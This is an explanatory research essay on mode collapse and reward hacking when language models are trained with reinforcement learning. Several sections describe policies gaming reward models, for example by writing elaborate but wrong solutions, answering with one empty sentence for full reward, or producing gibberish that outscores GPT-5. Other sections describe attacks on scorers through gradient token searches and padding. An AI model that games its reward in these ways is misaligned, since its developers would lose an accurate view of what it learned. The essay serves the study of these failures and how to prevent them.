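Mode collapse occurs when a policy gives almost all its probability to one of several good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better exploration or more computing power would not prevent it. Slight differences in reward lead to collapse when λ is small. If a rare correct answer and a common one earn the same reward, training does not change the ratio of their probabilities.

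Their remedy changes the rewards. In each batch, the algorithm finds the responses that score at least a threshold τ and picks the one with the highest reference probability, z, as an anchor. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

R(z) + λ · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

The second term exactly compensates for a lower reference probability, so at the optimum all responses above the threshold are equally likely. Responses below it keep their original rewards.

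To test the method, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers. With rescaled rewards, many runs produced both about equally often and still learned the format.

They also trained a chat model on a learned reward model and scored its answers with a second reward model not used in training. RLOO, a standard algorithm, scored 15.56 on the first reward model and 1.28 on the second. The rescaled version scored 15.42 and 1.45, and a variant with the two distributions in the KL penalty swapped scored 15.33 and 1.60. Spreading probability over more answers may have reduced the policy's dependence on the first model's mistakes. But the standard errors on the second model are about 0.1, so only the variant's advantage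 is reasonably clear.

Rescaling can also spread probability onto exploits. In the prime-number example, both programs score 1, so both clear the threshold. With λ = 0.01, rescaling raises the exploit's reward to 1.022, and the exploit's share of the probability on passing programs at the optimum rises from a tenth to a half. With 99 different correct programs and one exploit, the exploit's share would be only 1 per cent, so the outcome depends on how many distinct texts of each kind pass.

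If the exploit earns 0.05 more than the solution, rescaling helps instead. With ordinary training, about 94 per cent of the passing programs would use the exploit. Rescaling ignores reward differences above the threshold, so it cuts that share to 50 per cent. Reducing the share further requires a check that the exploit would not pass, such as more tests with other numbers.

### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

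The title of GX-Chen's paper seems to contradict a common argument that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where a generator model writes faulty reasoning steps and a process reward model learns to detect them. They train both models with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, and argue that the generator cannot collapse because every possible output keeps a non-zero probability.

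Juneja and colleagues are right that no response disappears entirely, because the factor e^(R/λ) in the formula for the optimum is never zero. But GX-Chen and colleagues are also right that almost all of the probability may go to one response. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores 0.5 less than the other, then with λ = 0.01 its probability at the optimum is about 2 × 10^−22 times the other's, too small for it to appear in practice. When responses tie exactly, the penalty does preserve real alternatives, because a response that starts with a tenth of the probability among the tied responses keeps a tenth.

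That holds for the best of all possible policies, which a real policy may be unable to represent. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model, in which the last symbol depends on the first. Its easiest way to pass reliably is to repeat one symbol.

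| λ | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

The filtered model would give almost half its probability to the six passing sequences that the policy dropped. Other policies of the same limited kind are much closer to the filtered model, but they fail more often, and training with a small λ penalizes failures heavily relative to a loss of variety.

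The same pressure may favour exploits. A policy that tries to solve hard programming problems will sometimes make mistakes, and it cannot select only the attempts that will pass. If honest attempts pass 80 per cent of the time and a memorised exploit always passes, the exploit earns a higher average reward, even though a correct program also scores 1. If we treat each approach as a single choice and the reference policy prefers honest attempts by 9 to 1, the optimum switches to the exploit once λ falls below about 0.09.

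### How training moves between tied responses

Even a policy that can represent the optimum may not reach it. In the simplest model of training, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse gradient ascent on expected reward in this model, without a KL penalty. They show that log(p_i/p_j), which measures how far response i leads response j, changes at the rate

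p_i (r_i − r̄) − p_j (r_j − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. If both responses pass, the rate is (p_i − p_j)(1 − r̄). The likelier response therefore extends its lead as long as some other responses fail, even though the two rewards are equal. The policy samples the likelier response more often, so that response receives more of the reinforcement.

The equation determines the whole path for the prime-number example if one treats the failing programs as a single response. The table compares the ratio of solution to exploit during plain gradient ascent with the ratio at the KL-penalised optimum for the same pass rate:

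| Pass rate | Plain gradient ascent | Optimum with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 25 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 90% | 73 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 99% | 238 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

Here training suppresses the exploit, because plain gradient ascent widens the lead of whichever passing response is more likely at the start. If the exploit had started at 9 per cent and the solution at 1 per cent, the same calculation would have ended with 238 exploits for every solution.

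Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable and say the lead grows exponentially. For equal pass-or-fail rewards, the lead grows more slowly than that. The factor 1 − r̄ shrinks as fewer responses fail, so in this example the ratio eventually grows only with the square root of training time. The policy can therefore keep a good deal of variety if training stops soon after it reaches a high pass rate.

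A proposed correction divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards. In a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm concentrated on one region, while the modified version covered all four. The modified version's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the standard algorithm. In a four-dimensional version with 16 regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. Like the rescaling method, this correction would give a solution and an exploit equal shares if it counted them as different outcomes.

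A KL penalty adds a term to the expected-reward update that pulls the ratio back towards 9 to 1. But the pull on each response is also multiplied by that response's current probability, so a response that training has almost eliminated recovers very slowly. This may explain why most runs in GX-Chen's experiment ended with only one number, despite a penalty that should have preserved the original ratio. Most of those runs settled on 1, the more likely answer under the original model. The optimum never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so any run that settled on 2 must have done so through chance in training.

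Dymetman found a similar effect in the three-symbol example after removing the restriction on the policy. The policy could now represent the filtered model, but training with a small λ still collapsed. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate λ substantially reduced the problem. Lowering λ gradually could therefore lead to a different policy from using a small λ throughout.

With a finite number of samples, a rare response may stop appearing altogether. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes an irreversible contraction in RLVR in which the probability of sampling valid alternatives vanishes. The paper attributes this to the combination of reinforcing successful responses and pushing down unsuccessful ones. For example, once a policy stops producing a correct but unusual proof, training can no longer reward that proof.

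### Collapse onto one strategy

Language models adjust shared weights, and one update can change the probabilities of many responses. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, therefore study groups of responses that updates strengthen or weaken together, which they call strategies. If an update reinforces response j, the log-probability of response i changes by approximately

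η · A_j · (U_i · U_j)

where η is the learning rate, A_j measures how much better j did than expected, and U is the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the weights. Responses with similar gradients rise and fall together. On a standard set of mathematics problems, these groups corresponded fairly well to solution methods that a person would recognise as distinct.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, training very probably concentrates on a single strategy for each problem while accuracy is still above zero and below 100 per cent. They also prove that good accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They conclude that concentration must eventually make accuracy collapse. In their experiments, accuracy dropped abruptly after a long period of apparent success with two families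 of language models and five training methods, one of which included a KL penalty.

This differs from the collapse that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which the policy keeps earning a high reward with less variety. It also differs from settling on an exploit, which would raise the measured pass rate. Huang's theorem on KL penalties applies when the best strategy's lead over the second-best is large relative to λ. In an exact tie the lead is zero, so the theorem does not apply and the preserved 9-to-1 ratio does not contradict it.

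To prevent collapse, Huang and colleagues have another language model list several solution methods for each training problem, prompt the policy to consider each one, and balance learning progress across them. Accuracy improved by up to 13.4 percentage points over the comparison methods. This approach balances the listed methods rather than spreading probability over every response that passes, so it is not designed to protect an exploit absent from the list. But a response that follows one of the prompts could still contain an exploit.

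*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes mode collapse to the usual update, which compares the reward for an action with the average for the current policy, so training can reinforce an above-average action indefinitely. The post proposes comparing the reward with a prediction for that action instead. Once the prediction is accurate, the update is zero, so each action receives only a finite amount of reinforcement. In the post's example, eating pizza earns 10 points and wireheading (tampering with one's own reward) earns 100. Under the proposed update, even a policy that starts out wireheading 99 per cent of the time does not end up wireheading all the time. The example uses a small table of values, so it does not show how well the update would work for a language model.

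### How fast an exploit spreads

An exploit grows fastest on prompts where nothing else passes. Suppose that the exploit earns 1 and all other responses earn 0. If one again treats the failing responses as a single response, the exploit's probability p grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)² under plain gradient ascent. The table gives the time for each stage, in arbitrary units:

| Exploit's share of responses | Time |
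|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 452 |
| From 1% to 50% | 54 |
| From 50% to 90% | 7 |

For 88 per cent of this time, the exploit appears in less than 1 per cent of responses. Someone who reads a hundred responses at regular intervals could easily miss it for most of the run and then find it in the majority of responses soon afterwards.

GRPO shortens the slow stage. Its standard version subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. If only one of 16 responses passes, its weight in the update is about 3.9. If 15 of the 16 pass, each gets about 0.26. An exploit for a problem that the policy otherwise always fails thus receives 15 times as much weight as a typical correct answer to an easy problem. With very large groups, the exploit's share would be below 1 per cent for about 63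 per cent of the time it takes to climb from 0.1 to 90 per cent.

In nearly all of GX-Chen's runs with ordinary rewards, a real language model went from two acceptable answers to only one within 500 training steps. Neither answer was an exploit, but when a verifier passes both an exploit and a correct answer, the algorithm has no information with which to treat them differently. The speed will vary with the learning rate, the number of prompts on which the exploit works and how often the original policy produces it, so 500 steps is not a general estimate.

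### Peaks that the policy never visits

These calculations all start from an exploit that the policy already produces occasionally. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to the assumption that a trained policy will seek the highest reward. Reward changes the weights after the policy has acted, strengthening the computations that led to the sampled behaviour, so a high score for something the policy never does has no effect on the weights.

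The objection is correct for many unintended peaks. If a policy writes a certain exploit once in 10^12 responses, a training run with 10 million responses has about a one in 100,000 chance of producing it. In McKinney's grid world, samplers performed well although the learned reward had false peaks in places they never entered. How likely a policy is to reach a peak can therefore matter more than how high the peak is.

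But if the exploit occurs once in a million responses, a run of ten million will contain about ten examples, and training reinforces each one. Ten may be too few for the exploit to become dominant before the run ends, because it grows so slowly at first. The risk is greater when one exploit works on thousands of prompts, because each success can make it more likely on the others.

An exploit can also become more likely before the policy has ever produced it. By Huang's formula, an update raises the probability of any response whose gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of a reinforced response. A policy that earns rewards for storing expected outputs in arithmetic tasks might then start doing the same in text tasks. The scorer can reinforce the exploit on text tasks only after the policy produces it there, and training on arithmetic makes that more likely.

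The objection is weakest when a system uses the scorer to choose its actions. A planning robot, for example, can simulate many sequences of movements, score the predicted results and carry out the sequence with the highest score. If the scorer overrates a sequence, the robot may choose it the first time the planner considers it, without any earlier reinforcement. More planning makes this more likely because the planner considers more sequences.

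Language models can use scorers in the same way. Juneja and colleagues use their process reward model to guide another model through a problem, with up to five candidates for each step. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates contain an error that the reward model always scores highest. Without selection, about 18 per cent of 20-step solutions would contain the error. If the reward model picks the best of five at every step, the figure rises to 63 per cent, even though nobody has trained the policy on these scores. If developers then train the policy on the selected solutions, it learns to make the error without search.

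## Two scorers of mathematical reasoning and the exploits they rewarded

Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, which gives training more detail than a single pass or fail at the end. The rule developers use to combine the step scores into one reward helps determine where the peaks lie. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two open families of these models for mathematics, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A policy trained on a Skywork scorer learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, while one trained on the Qwen scorer learned to write one sentence with no mathematics in it.

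### The last step and the lowest step

After each step, a Skywork scorer estimates the probability that the solution will succeed. The final estimate takes the whole solution into account, so Tiwari and colleagues use the last step's score as the reward. For the Qwen scorer, which looks for the first mistake, they use the lowest step score because one wrong step can ruin a solution. A third common rule, which *VersaPRM* (2025) defines alongside these two, averages the step scores.

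An invented example shows how the rules differ:

| Answer | Step scores | Last | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Flawed solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Flawed solution plus a confident closing step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| One opening sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

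Under the last-step rule, one overrated final step raises the flawed solution's score to match the correct one's. The lowest-step rule prevents this because each step's score depends only on the text up to that point, so adding a step at the end does not change the earlier scores and cannot raise the minimum.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove this and give a formula for the average. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, appending m steps with an average of ū changes the overall average by (ū − r̄) · m/(k + m). They also tested such padding on the Qwen scorer by taking correct solutions to school-level word problems, making the answers wrong, and adding confident "verification" steps. When they averaged the step scores, they found 44 cases in which the wrong version outscored the correct one, by up to 0.294. When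 they used the lowest step score instead, they found one. An edit that removes or rewrites the weakest step can still raise the minimum.

The lowest-step rule has its own weakness. It favours short answers, because each additional step is another chance for a low score. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5 per cent of sound steps, independently of one another. A correct 20-step solution then avoids a low score only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a correct one-step answer.

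All three rules give the same number for a one-step answer, so the reward depends on what the step score measures. A scorer trained to find mistakes may well give full marks to an opening sentence that makes no mathematical claim, because the sentence contains no mistake. A scorer that estimates the probability of success should instead give it roughly the probability of solving the problem from scratch.

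### Controlled edits

Tiwari and colleagues began by editing existing solutions, without optimising anything. They took solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which annotators marked where the reasoning first goes wrong, and used the language model GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit. Four kinds leave the reasoning intact, such as rewording a step or making it more verbose. These hardly affected Qwen-7B or Skywork-7B, whose average rewards fell by between 0.01 and 0.04. The other four kinds damage the reasoning or its connection to the question, so the reward ought to fall sharply:

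| Edit | Average change, Qwen-7B | Average change, Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises a mismatched question and Qwen largely does not. Their own averages suggest the reverse, so the claim that the two scorers fail on opposite edits is doubtful. The contrast within Qwen's results is clearer: its reward drops steeply when the numbers in the solution conflict with those in the question, but barely changes when there is no question. Without a question, there is nothing for the solution to conflict with, and the same is true of an answer that asserts nothing.

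Edits that add or move whole steps can have larger effects. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) applied such edits to 4,687 chains of reasoning and checked that the final answers stayed the same. Adding redundant steps raised the Qwen scorer's reward by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of cases, while the Skywork scorer was particularly sensitive to step order. If Shihab and colleagues averaged the step scores, as their analysis of extra steps assumes, the Qwen result is compatible with the small changes that Tiwari and colleagues measured using the minimum step score.

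### A gradient search for added tokens

In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for tokens that would raise the reward of incorrect solutions to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students.

A scorer is a neural network, so one can calculate how small changes in its input affect its output. But tokens cannot change by small amounts, so the search starts with a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each added position. It adjusts the blends to raise the average reward, while a growing penalty pushes each blend towards a single token. After 1,000 rounds, the result is intended to be an ordinary sequence of tokens. The same sequence had to work for eight flawed solutions to problems from 2024, and the experimenters then tried it on eight solutions to problems from 2025.

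For the Skywork scorers, they added the tokens after the solution. For Qwen, they put them between the question and the solution, because tokens after the first wrong step could not have raised the minimum. The table shows the average rewards without added tokens and with 100 of them:

| Scorer | 2024, without | 2024, with | 2025, without | 2025, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
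| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The smallest scorer gave almost full marks to wrong solutions followed by the tokens, which were typically formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The tokens worked nearly as well on the new problems, so their effect was not limited to the eight texts used in the search. Half as many tokens had a weaker effect but still raised the average reward on the new problems from 0.305 to 0.529. The larger Skywork scorer was much harder to exploit this way.

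The search failed with Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum of the step scores protects the scorer, because tokens that raise one step's score lower another's. The minimum also makes the search harder, since its gradient depends only on whichever step currently scores lowest.

The search may have worked badly. When it could add only one token, it ended at a reward of 0.355, far below the 0.658 that the solutions earned without any addition. A harmless token such as a line break would presumably have lowered the reward much less. The low figure therefore suggests that the search missed better tokens, so it is only weak evidence that the scorer is robust.

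### Basin volume

Tiwari and colleagues also tested how stable the high rewards were. They varied the optimised token sequence, plotted the average reward as a surface over these variations, and measured the volume under the surface, which they call the basin volume. For Skywork-1.5B with 100 tokens, the basin volume was 1.495 around the optimised sequence and 0.689 around a random one. They conclude that the optimised tokens lie on a wide peak, where the reward stays high after small changes. A wide peak matters more in practice than a narrow one because a policy can benefit from it without producing an exact string.

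The volume does not distinguish between height and width. Over a region with an area of 2, a constant reward of 0.75 gives a volume of 1.5. So does a reward of 0.95 over three quarters of the region and 0.15 over the rest, although only the second surface contains very high rewards. The surface is also only a two-dimensional slice of the landscape, while a sequence of 100 tokens can vary in many thousands of directions.

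A large basin volume does not by itself mean that the tokens raise the reward. With 100 tokens, Qwen had the largest basin volume of all, 1.570 compared with 0.421 around random tokens, but those tokens lowered the reward on both the solutions used for the search and the new ones.

### Training policies on the two scorers

For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems. The reward was the score from a process reward model, Skywork-1.5B in one run and Qwen-7B in the other. They checked the answers only to monitor accuracy.

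In the Skywork run, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed close to zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent. The policy had learned to produce text that resembled advanced mathematical reasoning but contained errors.

In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score was the maximum. Other sentences with no reasoning in them would presumably have scored about as well. The policy settled on one of them, which resembles the collapse among tied responses under pass-or-fail rewards.

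### The rephrasing test

The Skywork reward might have risen because the policy's reasoning had improved without yet producing right answers, or because the policy had picked up a style that the scorer overrates. To separate the two, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from 2025 while keeping the mathematics the same. They then compared three average rewards:

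| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 0.169, or about 43 per cent of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style.

They call the remaining 57 per cent of the gain the content component, but it need not reflect better reasoning, and the run's low accuracy gives little reason to think it does. A reworded solution can keep the same number of steps and the same confident final answer, and the scorer may overrate those too. The 43 per cent is therefore better read as the part of the gain that depended on exact wording than as the whole exploit.

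In the test with controlled edits, rewording lowered Skywork-7B's reward by only 0.02 on average. The comparison is imperfect because that test used a larger scorer and ordinary solutions. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with Skywork-1.5B would have been a better control. Still, the gap between 0.02 and 0.169 suggests that a scorer can be almost insensitive to wording in ordinary solutions and much more sensitive to it in text that a policy has optimised.

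### Why the search missed the empty sentence

Tiwari and colleagues write that the Qwen scorer "resists optimization entirely" in the gradient search, but ordinary policy training reached the scorer's maximum reward within 100 steps. A scorer can therefore have an unintended peak even when a search fails to find one.

The gradient search tested only complete flawed solutions with tokens added in front, and those tokens had to raise the score despite the flaw. The policy could leave the solution out, so even a perfect search over added tokens would have missed the policy's sentence.

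The policy could probably reach the empty sentence easily, because chat models often begin an answer to a mathematics problem with such a line, and the policy only had to learn to stop after it. A full solution and the empty sentence are many edits apart, but a modest change in the probability of stopping is enough to move the policy from one to the other. Whether two outputs are neighbours therefore depends on whether distance is measured in edits or in training updates.

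The successful search on Skywork-1.5B did not predict the policy's behaviour in detail either. The search found strings made up largely of connectives and formatting, while the policy exploited the same scorer by writing elaborate solutions. Knowing the first exploit would not have been enough to recognise the second.

### Collapse with stronger policies

The experiments were small. The gradient search used one random seed and eight solutions each from 2024 and 2025. The two sets had very different average rewards under Qwen before the search added any tokens (0.658 for 2024 and 0.287 for 2025). The policy training results come from one run with each scorer.

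The policy's weakness is a more serious limitation. A policy that solves 1 per cent of problems produces no correct solution in about 85 per cent of groups of 16 samples. In those groups, GRPO compares only wrong answers and reinforces the one with the best score, however highly the scorer would have rated a correct one. The Skywork run therefore shows that some wrong answers earn far more than others, but not that they earn more than correct solutions, which the policy could hardly ever write. The intended peak may have been just as high but out of the policy's reach.

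Experiments with more capable policies suggest that a policy's weakness is only part of the explanation. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a policy with an initial accuracy of about 53 per cent against three other process reward models, in separate runs. Accuracy collapsed within 30 to 40 steps in every run, to 2.2 per cent in one and zero in the other two. One run had improved slightly, to 55.2 per cent at step 20, before it failed. The scorer's training also matters. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies quickly exploited a scorer trained on ground-truth labels. Such failures still occurred with a scorer trained on a signal from a language model's own probabilities, but they were rarer and tended to be less severe.

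Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had already described empty answers in *Stop Summation*, where policies ended up replying "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or not replying at all. They explain that such scorers rate each step without access to the text after it, so the rating cannot reflect that nothing follows.

*PAPO* (2026), which uses a language model to judge the reasoning process, reports an exploit with parallels to the Skywork one. On harder problems, a policy trained on the judge's scores wrote answers two to three times as long as those of a policy rewarded for correct results. These longer answers drifted off topic and none was correct, but they remained well formatted and looked mathematical.

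These later results on the lowest-step rule are mixed. On medical questions, *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) found that accuracy stayed above the untrained model's when the reward was the lowest step score. When the reward was the average step score, it approached 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Averaging let the policy offset weak steps by adding high-scoring ones, as in the padding attack on the Qwen scorer. Using the lowest score can therefore block this exploit in settings where the policy does not discover the empty answer.

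Cheng and colleagues observed both effects in the same project. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a process reward model, without checking any answers. When the training objective added up the step rewards, the policy collapsed at training step 25, writing preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. When the objective used the lowest step reward instead, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent achieved by training on verified answers alone. This policy collapsed into irrelevant or empty replies only at training step 270. Unlike the much weaker policy trained on the Qwen scorer, it had learned a good deal of real mathematics before it found the exploit.

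Cheng and colleagues delayed the problem further by checking the final answer for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The empty reply received no reward on those problems, training remained stable, and the average score reached 53.3 per cent. But the added check did not always keep training stable. In another run, with a different base model and doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The verifier accepted them, the process reward model did not penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates.

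## Searching a reward model directly for its highest-scoring outputs

Training a policy reveals only the peaks that the policy happens to reach, and the gradient search on process reward models missed the empty sentence. Single-token answers need no search, because researchers can score every one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of RewardBench.

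### Every one-token answer

The experimenters gave each reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as the complete answer, and sorted the scores. The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of program code. The sorted list gives the exact global maximum among one-token answers, which sampling and gradient search cannot guarantee.

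All one-token answers are neighbours, because replacing the token turns any of them into any other. The list of their scores therefore has no separate peaks unless we group the answers by meaning.

Two of the ten models are the Gemma-based and Llama-based pair from one developer that scored "Love" and "Freedom" highest, respectively. The Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" 4.56 points and "felicity" 4.47, followed by forms of "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25 and "LIFE" 3.20. These are all reasonable answers with similar scores. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.11-point lead of "freedom" over "LOVE" means only a 53 per cent chance of being preferred.

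The lowest scores are more worrying. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. But the Llama-based model also gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear mainly in harmful, rejected responses in the training data. If so, the model learned a coincidence, as the reward models for simulated robots did. A wrongly low score creates no unintended peak, but it can steer a policy away from good answers that need the word.

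To compare the models with people, the team used about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, this means that two models order about 78 per cent of pairs the same way, and a model and the visitors about 65 per cent. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Some of the disagreement with people may arise because the visitors are not a representative sample and also saw pictures.

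Changing "greatest" to "best" in the original prompt made little difference to the scores. The scores did not simply reverse when the word was changed to "worst", as many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" prompts. A few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". Non-committal answers like these matter because a policy could use them on many prompts.

Common words also tended to score higher. After controlling for whether a word is positive or negative, the researchers found this effect in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A KL penalty favours text that is already likely under the reference policy, so the reward and the penalty might both favour common words. Christian and colleagues leave open how the two effects interact.

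### Longer answers

Exhaustive scoring quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. At 1,000 answers per second, scoring all 128,000 single-token answers takes about two minutes. Scoring all two-token answers would take 190 days, and all three-token answers 66,000 years.

Christian and colleagues therefore used gradients to suggest token swaps that would raise the score of a short answer. With the Gemma-based model, the word "LIFE" between a pair of asterisks and a full stop scored 9.4, about twice as much as the best single token. So the best one-token answer is not a local maximum if the search can add tokens. Neither "LIFE" nor the asterisks were among this model's twenty best single tokens, so that list did not indicate how well they would score together.

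When the prompt no longer asked for one word, searches from two starting texts ended at different strings with similar scores, 9.68 and 9.34. Both strings were ungrammatical but partly readable. Several local maxima of similar height in the reward landscape would explain this result, but the searches could also have stopped before reaching a maximum.

Scoring single tokens can thus show which ideas a reward model favours and where two models disagree. It shows little about how they judge formatting, grammar, argument or length, which only longer answers have. It also doesn't predict how a good answer begins, because a word like "The" can start a good answer but is a poor answer by itself.

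### High scores for text without meaning

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues looked for high scores outside ordinary language. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning to produce text that any reader would recognise as gibberish, with the reward model's score as the only feedback and no KL penalty. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2. For comparison, they scored answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 to the same 100 prompts:

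| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gibberish before training | −18.15 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 |
| Gibberish after training | +43.78 |

All 800 final texts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The average lead was 26.3 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. On a second reward model, built on Qwen, 93 and 98 per cent of the texts from two versions of the attack outscored GPT-5's answers.

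Random tokens score low, so the reward model does not overrate everything unfamiliar. Training found the rare kinds of gibberish that it does overrate. A reward model with high benchmark accuracy can still overrate them, because the benchmark compares ordinary answers.

It is less certain that the gibberish forms a separate peak, because the experiment did not look for a path of rising scores from good answers to high-scoring gibberish. The low scores of random and untrained gibberish suggest that on most paths between the two, the score drops before it rises. In another version of the attack on the same model, Zhang and colleagues cut the finished texts short. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 points on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than 30. The score did not rise steadily as the text grew, but the test cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the last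 256 tokens' content.

GPT-5's answers also don't establish the highest score possible in the intended region. Nobody had optimised them for this reward model, and individual answers scored as high as 30.6. A policy trained on the scores might write ordinary answers that score even higher.

### Whether a trained policy would reach such text

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) argue in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that a reward model's high scores for odd text do little harm in ordinary use. Best-of-n ranks only the base policy's outputs, and a KL penalty keeps a trained policy close to the base policy.

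The formula for the optimal policy gives weaker protection than this suggests. Suppose that a normal language model assigns each token of a 2,048-token piece of gibberish a probability of one in 100,000. The log-probability of the whole text is then about −23,600. The lead of 26.3 points adds 26.3/λ to the text's log-odds against ordinary answers. With λ = 0.01 this is 2,630, far too little to make up for the text's improbability. With λ = 0.001 it is 26,300, and the optimal policy would write almost nothing but gibberish. (If the policy could also write ordinary answers that score 30, the lead would shrink to about 14 points, and ordinary answers would win at both settings.)

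But a policy that starts from ordinary language would never sample this text in training, whatever the optimum is. It could reach the text only through a series of changes that each raised the score, which is unlikely because most gibberish scores low. The policy in the experiment didn't face this obstacle because it produced gibberish from the start.

Peaks in meaningless text matter more when a person rather than the policy supplies the text. For example, if a website ranks users' contributions with a reward model, users can submit anything because no KL penalty constrains them.

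Fluent unintended peaks are the greater danger for policy training because they are much closer to what language models write. Models already sometimes produce flattery, needless length, or an opening line with nothing after it. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, Adv-RM by Bukharin and colleagues, that looks for these peaks by training a language model to write readable responses that one reward model scores highly and others do not. Like an ensemble, it cannot find responses that all the reward models overrate.

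### Retraining on discovered failures

Once a search has found a false peak, developers can add it to the training data as a rejected response. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, uses a reward model to find that model's failures, then trains a new reward model on the original data plus those failures.

To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that whatever it writes is probably bad. At each position, the search considers the policy's five likeliest next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

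r(x, text so far) + α · log π(next token)

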